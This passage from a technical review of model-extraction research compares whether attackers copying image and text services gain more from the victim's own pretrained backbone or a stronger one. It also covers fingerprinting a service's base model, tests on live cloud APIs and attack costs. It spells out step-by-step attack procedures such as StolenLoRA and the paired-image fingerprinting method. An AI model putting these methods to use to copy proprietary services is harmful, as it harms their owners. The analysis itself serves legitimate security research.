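| 200 bird species (CUBS200) | 70.95 | 6.77 | 73.23 | 50.14 |
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech256) | 85.69 | 41.34 | 89.30 | 65.01 |
| 67 indoor scenes | 79.18 | 41.79 | 82.61 | 65.07 |
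| 101 dishes | 82.53 | 14.47 | 80.57 | 44.53 |
| 102 flowers | 76.24 | 14.16 | 87.46 | 61.16 |

With web photographs, changing the backbone reduced accuracy by 37 to 68 points. With StolenLoRA, the loss was between 18 and 36 points. (The paper's abstract mentions a success rate of up to 96.60 per cent, "even in cross-backbone scenarios". Success here means the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's, and that figure comes from an identical-backbone attack. The best cross-backbone result was 76.09 per cent.)

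StolenLoRA needs the names of the victim's classes. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns each class name into varied descriptions of a picture, specifying the subject, background, angle, lighting and style.
2. A public image generator draws one picture for each description.
3. The attacker trains a first copy on ten pictures per class, using the class names as labels. This takes no queries.
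4. The attacker generates more pictures and runs the copy on them. If the copy predicts the intended class with at least 95 per cent confidence, the attacker keeps that label without asking the victim.
5. From the remaining pictures, the attacker sends the victim those on which the copy is least confident.
6. The attacker trains the copy on both sets, gradually adjusting the labels towards the copy's own predictions to limit the effect of wrong ones, and repeats steps 4 to 6 until the budget runs out.

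Much of what the copy learns this way comes from the image generator and the class names, so the 50.14 per cent on birds overstates how much the attacker learned from the victim's answers.

The replacement backbone was probably much weaker than the victim's. Both were ViT-Base networks, but the victim's was pretrained on labelled images from ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images. The attacker's was a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of images, and it was pretrained on the 1.2 million images in ImageNet-1k. MAE features usually need substantial further training before they separate classes well, and LoRA at rank 4 allows only limited changes. The comparison lacks an important control, the accuracy of the MAE backbone when trained on correct labels with the same LoRA settings.

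The StolenLoRA results suggest what that control would show. StolenLoRA's pictures are on topic and most of them probably match their class names, so training on them resembles ordinary training for the task. Shared weights should matter least under these conditions, but the MAE copies still fell 18 to 36 points behind. Poor features explain that gap more easily than the lack of shared starting weights does.

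The even larger losses with web photographs could come from losing the shared weights or simply from a weak starting model. Accuracy fell most on birds, dishes and flowers, the three tasks whose images differed most from the web photographs. This fits the theory that a shared start helps most when queries are off topic, but a weak starting model can produce the same pattern on its own. Neither XLNet nor QANet shared weights with the BERT victim, yet switching from real questions to Wikipedia queries lowered XLNet's score by 3.6 points and QANet's by 20.7. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore poor evidence that the attacker needs the victim's own weights.

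Wang and colleagues also trained an MAE copy on the victim's own training images and compared the two models' probabilities. The models differed more on unrelated web images than on the task's test images, and Wang and colleagues attribute the larger difference to the different backbones. But the five SQuAD victims that Krishna and colleagues trained from one backbone also agreed much less on artificial questions than on real ones. Without a copy that has the same backbone as the victim for comparison, we can't tell how much the backbone contributed.

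### Are victims with strong backbones easier to copy?

*Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj, Varma and Arora, 2024) argues that building a service on the strongest public models makes it easier to steal. The paper compares large vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which it calls foundation models, with older ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The attacker sent 5,000 ImageNet photographs, received only hard labels, and set aside a tenth of the answers for choosing settings. In the main experiments, the copy was a frozen ViT-L/16, the largest of the transformers, with a new head.

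Among CIFAR-10 victims whose owners had trained only the head, the copy agreed with a ViT-L/16 victim on 94.28 per cent of test images, but with a ResNet-18 victim on only 73.20 per cent. These victims also differed greatly in accuracy. The table compares them with victims whose owners had fine-tuned the whole network, with all figures in per cent.

| Victim's backbone | Head only: victim's accuracy | Head only: agreement | Full fine-tuning: victim's accuracy | Full fine-tuning: agreement |
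|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.74 | 73.20 | 96.54 | 90.89 |
| ResNet-34 | 81.96 | 77.85 | 97.41 | 93.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.24 | 71.56 | 97.62 | 93.80 |
| ResNet-101 | 84.64 | 75.39 | 98.42 | 93.10 |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.38 | 82.31 | 98.33 | 94.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.12 | 91.10 | 98.33 | 91.06 |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.61 | 94.28 | – | – |

A copy's agreement with its victim depends heavily on how often the victim is right. A perfect classifier that had never seen any victim's answers would agree with the ViT-L/16 victim on 97.61 per cent of images and with the ResNet-18 victim on 80.74 per cent, because those are the victims' accuracies. That is a gap of 17 points, compared with the measured gap of 21. The copy of the ResNet-18 victim was more accurate than the victim, at 82.97 per cent, because it had learned the task without learning all of the victim's mistakes.

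Full fine-tuning brought all the CIFAR-10 victims to at least 96 per cent accuracy, and most of the difference in agreement disappeared. The ViT-B/16 victim was then harder to copy than three of the four ResNets.

Results on the other two tasks were mixed. Among fully fine-tuned victims on Indoor-67 (67 kinds of indoor scene), agreement was 54 to 56 per cent for the transformers and 41 to 49 per cent for the ResNets, but the transformers were also more accurate. On Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object), the copy agreed with the ResNet-101 victim on 61.67 per cent of images and with the ViT-B/16 victim on 56.98 per cent, even though the ViT-B/16 victim was more accurate. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that foundation models are easier to steal. An owner who chose a weaker backbone for protection would often get a worse service with little or no added protection.

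### Why the right frozen backbone was not enough

On Indoor-67, the ViT-L/16 copy agreed with the head-only ViT-L/16 victim on 60.52 per cent of images, even though the attacker had exactly the right features and needed to recover only the head. This is consistent with the algebraic attack because the victim's answers carried less information here than they did in that attack.

ViT-L/16 produces embeddings with 1,024 entries, so a head for 67 classes has 67 × 1,024 weights and 67 biases, or about 68,700 unknown numbers. A hard label with 67 possible values carries at most log₂ 67, or 6.07 bits. 5,000 answers therefore carry at most about 30,000 bits, less than half a bit for each unknown number. If the service had returned precise probabilities, 1,025 suitable queries would have been enough to recover the head, up to a shift in weights and bias shared by all classes.

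The attacker was in a much better position on CIFAR-10, where the head has 10,250 numbers and the 5,000 answers carry up to 16,600 bits, or about 1.6 bits per number. But this ratio doesn't fully explain the results. On Caltech-256, the answers supply only about 0.15 bits per number, yet agreement was 62.94 per cent, slightly higher than on Indoor-67. The queries suited Caltech-256 better because ImageNet shares more classes with it than with Indoor-67.

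### The victim's own backbone against a stronger one

The supplement to the 2025 version of *Examining the Threat Landscape* has the most useful data on whether an attacker should match the victim's backbone or use the strongest model. In these runs, the attacker used the victim's backbone instead of ViT-L/16, and both the owner and the attacker trained only the head. The table shows the copies' percentage agreement with the victim for each backbone choice.

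| Victim's backbone | Indoor-67: victim's own | Indoor-67: ViT-L/16 | Caltech-256: victim's own | Caltech-256: ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 41.94 | 40.22 | 25.27 | 46.23 |
| ResNet-34 | 45.22 | 39.63 | 44.89 | 52.39 |
| ResNet-50 | 42.69 | 44.70 | 34.56 | 44.80 |
| ResNet-101 | 39.79 | 36.72 | 38.25 | 56.75 |
| ViT-S/16 | 58.73 | 49.70 | 61.23 | 54.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.49 | 46.79 | 61.14 | 54.72 |
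| ViT-L/16 | 58.51 | 60.52 | 60.95 | 62.94 |

The last row gives two results for the same attack, which differ by about 2 points, so differences of that size elsewhere in the table may be due to chance.

For the ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 victims, the matching backbone beat ViT-L/16 by 5 to 9 points, although ViT-L/16 is larger and gave its own victims higher accuracy. For ResNet victims, ViT-L/16 beat the matching backbone by 7 to 21 points on Caltech-256, but on Indoor-67 the matching backbone did about as well or slightly better. Matching seems to help when the victim's backbone is good, while a poor backbone limits the copy even if it matches.

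(On CIFAR-10, ViT-L/16 was better against three of the four ResNets and about equal on the fourth. The ViT-B/16 results can't be compared there, because the victim's accuracy was 94.12 per cent in one set of runs and 86.93 in the other.)

The supplement also includes three versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their pretraining. One learned from labelled ImageNet-21k images, DINO from ImageNet-1k without labels, and CLIP from two billion captioned images. In each case the attacker used the same backbone as the victim. On Indoor-67, the victims had similar accuracy, between 80 and 84 per cent, but agreement was 51.49 per cent for ImageNet-21k, 57.91 for DINO and 69.70 for CLIP. Sharing and architecture were the same in all three attacks, so the 18-point difference between ImageNet-21k and CLIP must come mostly from the features themselves.

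Raj and colleagues' explanation fits this result. Strong backbones already place images of the same class close together, so the head's task is simple. An attacker with equally good features then needs fewer answers to find a similar head. The attacker needs good features for this, but not necessarily the victim's weights.

### Reconciling "same" with "strong"

For an attacker who wants accuracy, having a strong starting model matters more than having the same one as the victim. Krishna and colleagues found this for text, and Ahamed and colleagues found large gains from pretraining even where the attacker and victim probably had no pretrained model in common. Matching the victim's starting model still helps. The best estimates of the gain are about 2 points for BERT, 6 to 9 for ResNet-34 against VGG16, and 5 to 9 for agreement with the smaller vision transformers. Wang and colleagues found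 much larger losses without a match, but their replacement model was probably a poor one. In the text experiment, XLNet was a better model than the BERT it replaced. These choices of replacement partly explain why the text result favours a strong starting model and the image result favours a matching one.

How much each side trains its backbone also affects the result. Krishna and colleagues trained all the weights in both models, so an XLNet copy's features could change to fit the victim's answers. Wang and colleagues allowed only LoRA updates, and most of Raj and colleagues' attackers could train only a head. The less an attacker can change the backbone, the more the copy depends on its initial features. Sharing a pretrained model also helps most when the owner has changed it little, so light adaptation on both sides should make it more useful for the attacker to start from the same model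 as the owner.

Raj and colleagues' comparison between types of attacker has a flaw of this kind, because the ResNet attacker trained all its layers while the transformer attackers trained only their heads. Against a head-only ViT-B/16 victim on Indoor-67, a ResNet-34 copy reached 25.44 per cent agreement and a ViT-L/16 copy reached 46.79 per cent. Against smaller victims on Indoor-67 and Caltech-256, ResNet-34 did as well as the transformers or better. The apparent benefit from similar architectures may therefore come from the difference in training.

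How much a matching backbone helps may also depend on whether the service returns probabilities or hard labels. Wang and colleagues repeated their attack with hard labels, using the version of StolenLoRA that sends its generated pictures to the victim without selecting among them. Accuracy on birds fell from 75.35 to 67.00 per cent with the victim's backbone, while accuracy on Caltech256 rose from 51.75 to 56.69 per cent with the MAE backbone. An attacker with the same features as the victim can use the fine detail in the probabilities, as in the algebraic attack. An attacker with other features may be unable to reproduce that detail, and trying to do so may even make it learn the task less well. If so, experiments with hard labels, such as those of Raj and colleagues, understate how much a shared backbone helps an attacker when the service returns probabilities.

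The accuracy a copy loses when the victim returns only hard labels also depends on the number of classes, which makes studies harder to compare. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, hiding the probabilities lowered the copy's accuracy from 54.8 to 18.0 per cent for 200 bird species, but only from 92.4 to 91.6 per cent for 43 kinds of traffic sign. The attacker had the victim's starting weights in both cases.

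Matching may also help because the two models have similar features, even if their weights differ. Networks pretrained on the same images can learn many of the same distinctions, which would explain why a VGG16 copy of a ResNet-34 victim lost only about 5 points. This would also fit the Gecko result above, where reusing the public parts gave attackers no consistent gain. Hiding the backbone's name gives an owner little protection if several popular alternatives have similar features.

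Raj and colleagues already had two backbones suitable for a fair test, and had trained victims and attackers on both. On Caltech-256, ViT-B/16 victims reached 87.67 per cent accuracy with the ImageNet-21k weights and 87.66 per cent with the DINO weights. Attackers that started from the same backbone as their victim reached 61.14 and 62.19 per cent agreement, respectively. If attackers that started from the other backbone also reached about 61 per cent, shared weights would have contributed almost nothing. Any large drop would be due to the mismatch, since the two backbones are equally good.

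## Finding out which public model a service is built on

An attacker who wants to start from the victim model's backbone has to know which one it is. If the owner doesn't name it, the attacker can often infer it from the model's outputs, as long as the backbone is among the attacker's candidates and the owner hasn't changed it much. For image services with frozen backbones, a few hundred queries were usually enough.

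### Pairs of images with the same features

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, identify the backbone by sending the victim pairs of images. (They call the public model the "teacher" and the model built on it the "student".) The attacker needs a list of candidate backbones to download and some ordinary photographs, which can be unrelated to the victim's task. The attack has five steps:

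1. The attacker runs a photograph through one candidate and stores its embedding.
2. Starting from a plain grey image, the attacker adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until the candidate gives this image nearly the same embedding as the photograph. The result usually looks like an abstract, noisy pattern.
3. The attacker repeats this for other photographs and for every other candidate. So far, the victim has received no queries.
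4. The attacker sends both images of each pair to the victim and counts how often they get the same label.
5. The attacker picks the candidate with the largest share of matching pairs. If that share is below a threshold (30 per cent for tasks with five or more classes), the attacker concludes that the backbone isn't on the list.

This works because the victim's logits are given by A·g(x) + b. If the victim uses the candidate unchanged, the logits for a photograph x and its noisy partner x′ differ by A·(g(x′) − g(x)). This difference is close to zero because the attacker made the two embeddings nearly equal, so the victim will usually give both images the same label, whatever its task. With another backbone, the two images normally have very different embeddings, and their labels match only by chance.

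Chen and colleagues tested 126 victims, one for each combination of seven backbones, six tasks and three head designs. All the backbones were frozen, and the victims returned no probabilities. The table shows how often the attacker chose the right backbone, using pairs made from photographs or from images of random noise.

| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Right, from photographs | Right, from noise |
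|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 70 | 84% | 42% |
| 10 | 140 | 95% | 51% |
| 50 | 700 | 100% | 63% |
| 100 | 1,400 | 100% | 65% |

Two of the seven candidates were versions of AlexNet, an early image network, trained by different organisations. The attack distinguished between them, so it can identify the weights as well as the architecture.

Noise worked less well because victim models often put most noise images into one class, so a pair matches regardless of which candidate it was made for. Chen and colleagues therefore ignore matches on the most common label and accept a result only if at least seven matches remain. With 100 noise pairs per candidate, only 41 of the 126 results met this condition, but all 41 were right.

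An earlier attack by Wang et al. (2018), not the group behind StolenLoRA, also identified the public model behind transfer-learned image classifiers. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the attacker makes an image whose embedding under the candidate model is almost all zeros. If the victim uses that candidate with a linear head, A·g(x) nearly vanishes and the output depends almost entirely on the biases b. The attacker needs the victim's confidence values to recognise this, so the method doesn't work when the victim returns only hard labels.

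### Pre-trained Encoder Inference

*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the same principle with a more limited attacker, who can't download the candidates but can get embeddings from them through a paid interface. Without the weights, the attacker can't compute which way to change the pixels and has to estimate the best direction for each step. To do this, the attacker changes the image slightly in 100 random directions, forwards and backwards, and measures how the distance between the embeddings changes. Each image takes 100 steps.

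For each candidate, the attacker makes five such images for each of ten photographs. This takes one million queries to the candidate (10 × 5 × 100 × 200) and costs about $100. With six candidates, the victim receives only the ten photographs and 300 artificial images.

A candidate's score is the share of its 50 images that get the same label as the photograph they imitate. To decide whether one score stands out, the attacker converts each score to a z-score by subtracting the average score of all the candidates and dividing by their standard deviation. The attacker names a candidate only if it is the only one with a z-score above 1.7.

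Fu and colleagues tested 18 image classifiers, one for each combination of six frozen backbones and three tasks (CIFAR-10, house numbers and 101 kinds of food). Using hard labels, they identified the backbone of 16 of the 18 classifiers. Both failures were on house numbers, where the attacker named no candidate.

They also tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images. They asked the model itself to rate the similarity of each pair of images from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.73 for its real image backbone, a version of CLIP, and between 0.57 and 0.66 for the other six candidates.

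The rule for naming a candidate is fragile, because a z-score shows how far a candidate stands out from the others but not how often its images matched. If only one of N candidates has any matches, its z-score is always (N − 1)/√N, however few they are. With six candidates this is 2.04. On the food task, a single match in 50 was enough to identify CLIP correctly. (With four candidates or fewer, the z-score can't exceed 1.5, so the attacker could never name anything.)

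### When identification fails

Both attacks can identify the wrong backbone if the right one isn't on the list of candidates. Chen and colleagues built 18 victim models on GoogLeNet, which was not on their list. The attacker correctly rejected every candidate for 13 of them but chose a wrong backbone for the other five. The attacker also wrongly identified a backbone for five of the 36 victims trained from scratch.

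Fu and colleagues ran six tests on CIFAR-10 with the right backbone removed from the list, and in one of them the attacker named a wrong backbone. The scores show that this error too came from a single match in 50. Yet they claim in the paper's introduction that the attack never makes such errors. Requiring a score above 2 per cent would have prevented this error, but it would also have ruled out some correct results on the food task, where the right backbone scored as little as 2 per cent.

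The severity of this problem depends on how many backbones owners actually use. Fu and colleagues argue that a short list is enough because most services rely on a few well-known suppliers. That is plausible for popular models, but an attacker would need a much longer list to cover the many fine-tuned versions people share online.

Fine-tuning weakens the attack because the victim no longer computes the embeddings that the attacker matched. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as the owner retrained more of the backbone. The evidence became much less clear for three networks with batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages from the training data. Fine-tuning updates those averages as well as the weights, which may change the embeddings considerably. The size of the weight changes probably matters more than the number of weights the owner trains.

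The owner may also discard some of the backbone's last layers and build on the features below them. The attacker still identified all 126 backbones when the owner dropped the last block of layers, even without knowing where the owner had cut, but only 66 per cent when the owner dropped the last two blocks. Early layers detect edges and textures, which differ less from one backbone to another.

Both attacks work with hard labels alone, but these labels provide little evidence when the task has few classes. On three dog-and-cat classifiers built on VGG16, pairs made for VGG19, a closely related network, matched 66, 76 and 86 per cent of the time. On classifiers with 100 classes, such pairs matched between 4 and 13 per cent of the time.

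### Identifying the base of a language model

Chen and colleagues expected their strategy to work on text models such as BERT but didn't test it on them. Making the pairs would be harder for text, because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel. Researchers have developed other tests for generative language models, mainly to help developers find out who is using their models without permission, but an attacker can use these tests too.

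The simplest test compares the next word each model produces. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, 2025) send random sentence openings to the service and to the candidate public model, and count how often both continue with the same word piece. Any two language models will sometimes agree, so they also measure how often the service agrees with unrelated models. They accept the candidate as the parent only if it agrees with the service significantly more often than every unrelated model does. In tests on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights, 90 to 95 per cent of the links they reported were real, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of the real links.

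*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) optimises the prompts instead of drawing them at random, so that a candidate model and its descendants prefer the same word pieces. The paper reports high detection rates and almost no false alarms on five base models and about 700 modified versions.

Both methods did much worse in a later comparison. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested them on 770 pairs of models and measured how often a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one, where guessing gives 0.5. The next-word method got 0.461 and the optimised prompts 0.428 when the candidate was a raw pretrained model, and 0.722 and 0.615 when the candidate had already been trained to follow instructions.

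The likely cause is the chat template, the fixed text that a chatbot adds around each message. A template changes how a model words its reply, and most of the models under test received prompts inside one, while the raw candidates received plain prompts. When every model received plain prompts, the next-word method rose to 0.988, slightly above the 0.965 for Zhang and colleagues' method. But an attacker usually can't remove a commercial chatbot's template, so the lower figures are more relevant here.

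Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of wording by asking multiple-choice questions. From a pool of 3,000, they select 40 to which the candidate gives the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, and to which an unrelated model rarely gives that answer. Correct answers would be poor evidence, because good models share them. With 40 questions selected for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version gave the same answer to 39, and an unrelated model from the same company gave the same answer to 10. With 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

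Asking each question with the options in four different orders takes 160 queries per candidate. The attacker also needs about 600 queries to find a question format that the service answers reliably. Across the 770 pairs, the method scored 0.967. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8 per cent of related pairs. An attacker who compared a service with 100 unrelated models at this threshold would expect about one false match.

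A match also doesn't reveal the exact starting weights. Zhang and colleagues count two models as related if they belong to the same family, which includes the raw model, its instruction-tuned version and other descendants. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that allows for this kind of ambiguity by returning a set of possible source models, which contains all the true ones with a chosen probability. An attacker could then try each model in the set.

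Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy fine-tuning is a problem for language models too, because training on large and varied data may remove most of the similarity to the parent. The multiple-choice method also works only on services that can answer multiple-choice questions. A sentiment classifier built on BERT can't, so these results provide little evidence about the text services in most of the copying experiments above.

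### Recognising a model from its execution

Another approach identifies the pretrained model from traces of its execution on a graphics processor. The attacker must be able to observe the hardware, which an ordinary customer sending queries cannot do. In *Revealing Secrets From Pre-trained Models* (2022), Al Rafi, Feng and Jeon found that versions of BERT from different publishers had distinct timing patterns, and that fine-tuning left these patterns almost unchanged. In a follow-up, *Decepticon* (2023), Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues collected traces from 70 pretrained and 170 fine-tuned models and recognised the pretrained model in 90.78 per cent of tests without added noise. In the paper's examples, almost half the weights changed by less than 0.002 during fine-tuning, while the gaps between a fine-tuned model and an unrelated pretrained one were at least 20 times larger. This supports the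 assumption that fine-tuned models stay close to their public starting point.

### How much the attacker gains from knowing

Fu and colleagues also tested how much the right backbone improves the copy. They attacked three services built on a frozen ResNet-50. They sent 50,000 ImageNet photographs, received scores for every class, and trained a new head on either the victim's backbone or CLIP ViT-L/14. The table gives the results in per cent. The second and third columns show the accuracy an owner gets from each backbone with real training data.

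| Task | Owner's accuracy: ResNet-50 | Owner's accuracy: CLIP | ResNet-50 copy: accuracy | ResNet-50 copy: agreement | CLIP copy: accuracy | CLIP copy: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.88 | 98.11 | 91.48 | 98.16 | 77.35 | 73.69 |
| House numbers | 67.22 | 82.58 | 55.80 | 62.02 | 8.60 | 8.16 |
| Food | 68.66 | 94.66 | 62.61 | 76.35 | 29.62 | 24.14 |

CLIP was the better backbone for an owner on every task but the worse one for the attacker. Weak features therefore can't explain the loss, as they probably could when Wang and colleagues replaced the victim's backbone with MAE. This is strong evidence that a matching backbone can beat a stronger one, although it covers only one victim backbone and one alternative. (The paper's claim that identification makes copying 2 to 20 times better compares the matching copy with one that had no pretraining at all.)

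On Caltech-256, by contrast, Raj and colleagues' attacker copied ResNet victims better when it started from ViT-L/16 than from the matching ResNets. That attacker received only hard labels, so the result probably understates the value of a shared backbone. Fu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With hard labels, the matching copy's lead in agreement shrank from 54 to 21 points on house numbers and from 52 to 34 on food, though it stayed at about 24 on CIFAR-10.

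The attacker may not need a separate test to identify the backbone. They can use the same stored answers to train one copy on each candidate backbone, holding back a tenth of the answers to see which copy predicts them best. This takes more computation but no extra queries. For a frozen backbone and a linear head, the attacker can compare the errors of the algebraic fits instead. If the victim's backbone isn't among the candidates, this procedure still finds the candidate that imitates the victim best, at least on inputs like the queries.

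Identifying the backbone is therefore most useful, and also easiest, when the owner has frozen it and the attacker wants a copy whose outputs closely match the original's. Full fine-tuning makes the backbone harder to recognise, but an attacker who mainly wants accuracy then has less need to know it, as the XLNet copies of BERT showed.

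## Live services, generative models and the worth of a copy

Almost every victim so far was a model the researchers had trained themselves. A customer of a commercial service usually doesn't know its backbone, its training data or how the provider processes inputs and answers. Researchers who attacked live services copied simple ones closely for a few dollars, but their copies of harder ones were poor.

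### Tests on live cloud services

In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked four image services hosted by Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. They told both companies beforehand and reported the results to them afterwards.

Only the two Clarifai models were a vendor's own products. One classifies images as safe or unsafe to view at work, and the other sorts them into gore, drugs, explicit, suggestive and safe. For the Azure tests, the researchers uploaded labelled pictures of traffic signs and flowers, and Azure trained a model on them without revealing how.

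The attacker collected unlabelled images suited to the task and trained a ResNet-50 on them. The most successful training method overall was SimCLR, which crops, recolours and blurs each image in different ways and teaches the network to give versions of the same image similar embeddings. The attacker then queried the service in rounds, each time sending the images on which the copy was least certain. The table shows percentage agreement with the victim. The baseline is a copy trained on the service's answers to randomly chosen images.

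| Service | Queries | Cost | Baseline | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai: safe or unsafe | 1,080 | $1.30 | 50.25 | 91.50 |
| Clarifai: five categories | 960 | $1.15 | 79.74 | 85.10 |
| Azure: 17 kinds of flower | 1,500 | $3.00 | 22.35 | 50.00 |
| Azure: 43 traffic signs | 4,000 | $8.00 | 41.84 | 46.55 |

With 1,800 queries, costing $2.16, agreement with the safe-or-unsafe service reached 95.1 per cent.

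The traffic-sign result is surprisingly low given that the attacker queried the model with the victim's own training images. Azure's model was not necessarily hard to copy, though. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* reports a much better copy of another traffic-sign model, but that attack used 100,000 queries and started from a pretrained model. The Azure attacker had 4,000 queries and, it seems, no public pretrained model.

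On the safe-or-unsafe service, SimCLR raised agreement from chance level to over 90 per cent, even though the attacker didn't use the victim's weights. This supports the view that any good pretraining helps. But the baseline seems to have lacked both the unlabelled training and the selection of uncertain images, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Face++, a supplier of face recognition. The services read facial expressions or judged the sentiment of a text. The attacker sent 80 per cent of a public dataset to the service and tested the copy on the rest. Copies that started from random weights agreed with the service on 63 to 85 per cent of the test items and were correct on 49 to 77 per cent.

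On the same set of face images, agreement was 63.53 per cent with Amazon's service and 83.98 per cent with Microsoft's. Amazon sorts expressions into eight classes, while the dataset and the other services use seven, which may explain part of the gap.

Liang and colleagues also tried pretrained copies, and concluded that pretraining mattered more than the copy's architecture or size. They dispute an earlier claim that using the victim's architecture makes an attack much more effective. Choosing queries by the copy's uncertainty helped only marginally and sometimes made results worse. They note that cloud services reject images of random noise, which would stop attacks whose generator has to start from noise.

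### What the live tests leave unknown

The attackers didn't know which backbone any live service used, or whether it was a public one, so the live results can't show whether an attacker gains from having the same backbone as the victim. In all the experiments that can show this, the researchers attacked their own models.

A home-built victim model also has no provider to watch its traffic and close accounts. This may matter less than it seems. *Caliber* (2026) assumes that a provider can't reliably tell extraction from heavy legitimate use, because the two overlap in volume and in the kinds of query sent. This assumption is untested in the paper, but it is consistent with attacks that need only a thousand ordinary images.

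The agreement figures also come from public datasets or from images that the attackers collected. A company's real customers may send harder or more unusual inputs, and earlier experiments showed that agreement can drop sharply on such inputs. Both live studies date from 2023, and the providers may have replaced their models since.

### The objection about access to data

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers have exaggerated the threat. According to the paper, most attacks succeed because the attacker already has inputs like the victim's training data. Such an attacker could pay people to label those inputs and train a model without copying the victim's. The victim's model serves only as a "labeling oracle", a source of labels.

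They tested this with an image classifier for CIFAR-10 and a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI. The attacker received a random part of the victim's training inputs, without the correct labels, and sent only those as queries. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with 10% of the victim's inputs | 79.21 | 77.85 |
| Copy with 50% of the victim's inputs | 92.09 | 81.94 |
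| Victim | 95.54 | 83.64 |

Shafran and colleagues then compared three ways of labelling the same inputs: the victim's probabilities, the victim's top label and the correct answer from the dataset. The top label and the correct answer worked equally well. Using the victim's probabilities added about 4 points when the attacker had few inputs and nothing when the attacker had many.

Queries from other sources also added little once the attacker had good data. An attacker with half the victim's inputs could fill the rest of the query budget with random inputs, related public data or, for MNLI, Wikipedia sentences. The best of these raised accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points on MNLI.

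If shared starting weights made the victim's answers especially informative, as the theory holds, those answers should have improved the copy clearly more than correct labels did. The MNLI copy probably started from BERT-base, like its victim, yet its accuracy hardly benefited. But the theory predicts the smallest advantage for on-topic queries such as these, and Shafran and colleagues measured accuracy, not agreement with the victim.

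To test what off-topic queries contribute, they also modified the victim to return a plausible answer unrelated to its real prediction whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Copies that relied on off-topic images became much less accurate. Copies of the MNLI model that relied on Wikipedia sentences or random words lost less accuracy, because the victim was confident about many of those queries and returned its real predictions.

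The researchers attribute this to the many common words that random words and Wikipedia sentences share with the real data. When they built strings letter by letter, so that most "words" didn't exist, the extra queries helped much less. This supports the earlier suggestion that random words work because the model was trained on the words themselves.

### When stealing labels would pay

A public backbone strengthens the objection. Fine-tuning a pretrained model takes few labels, which makes the resulting model easy to copy but also lets an honest competitor build one with little labeled data.

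Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon. An attack that needs 20 million generated images would cost less than $2,400 only if each query cost less than $0.00012. An attacker who needs only 3,000 queries could pay up to 80 cents for each within the same budget.

Actual query prices were far below 80 cents. Clarifai charged $1.20 per thousand queries, or 0.12 cents each, while Amazon charged 4 cents for a human label. At Clarifai's rate, labels for 60,000 images would cost $72 instead of $2,400. Querying the victim would save $2,328, which is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time, so the objection is convincing for tasks that anyone can label.

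It is much weaker when the labels need an expert and the attacker already has the inputs. If a specialist charges $5 to read a scan and a competitor holds 30,000 unread scans, the specialist's labels would cost $150,000, while labels from a service that charged Clarifai's rate would cost $36. (The $5 is made up, and a medical service would probably charge more per query.) Shafran and colleagues themselves make an exception for medical data, where equipment and dealings with data suppliers make up most of the cost.

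Private inputs pose a different problem from costly labels, because an attacker without medical scans has to query the model with other images, which makes the copy less accurate. When Orekondy and colleagues copied an eye-disease classifier using unrelated photographs, the copy was about 10 percentage points less accurate than the original. This avoided the cost of collecting medical images, but a diagnostic model that much worse than the original may have no buyers.

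Shafran and colleagues deliberately exclude attackers who want a copy that agrees with the victim model. Those attackers need the victim's own answers, because human labellers can't supply its mistakes.

They also doubt reports of copying with very few queries, such as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' extraction of a BERT sentiment model with about 2,000. Their doubt is reasonable for fine-tuned victims, since that test used the task's own sentences and SST-2 is an easy task. Shafran and colleagues found that 5 per cent of SST-2's training inputs was enough for a good copy. The doubt doesn't apply to a frozen backbone, where the attacker can compute the head from ordinary inputs.

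### Generative models built on open weights

A company can also download a language model with open weights, fine-tune it on private examples and sell access to the result. An attacker who identifies the base model can start from the same weights.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined chatbot imitators that did not share a base model with the stronger models they copied. It concluded that imitation copied style more than ability, so the imitator's base model limited how capable it could become. A shared base removes much of that limit, because the attacker's model already has the ability the product inherited from its base. Training on the product's answers has to supply only what fine-tuning added.

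How hard it is to copy a fine-tuned model depends on what the owner added. A consistent tone or answer format appears in every reply, so an attacker may need only a few replies to copy it. Facts from a firm's private files appear only in answers to relevant questions, which the attacker may not know to ask. Some of a product's value may also come from outside the model, such as from a search tool that looks up private documents. A copy can reproduce individual answers that depend on the tool, but it doesn't include the tool itself.

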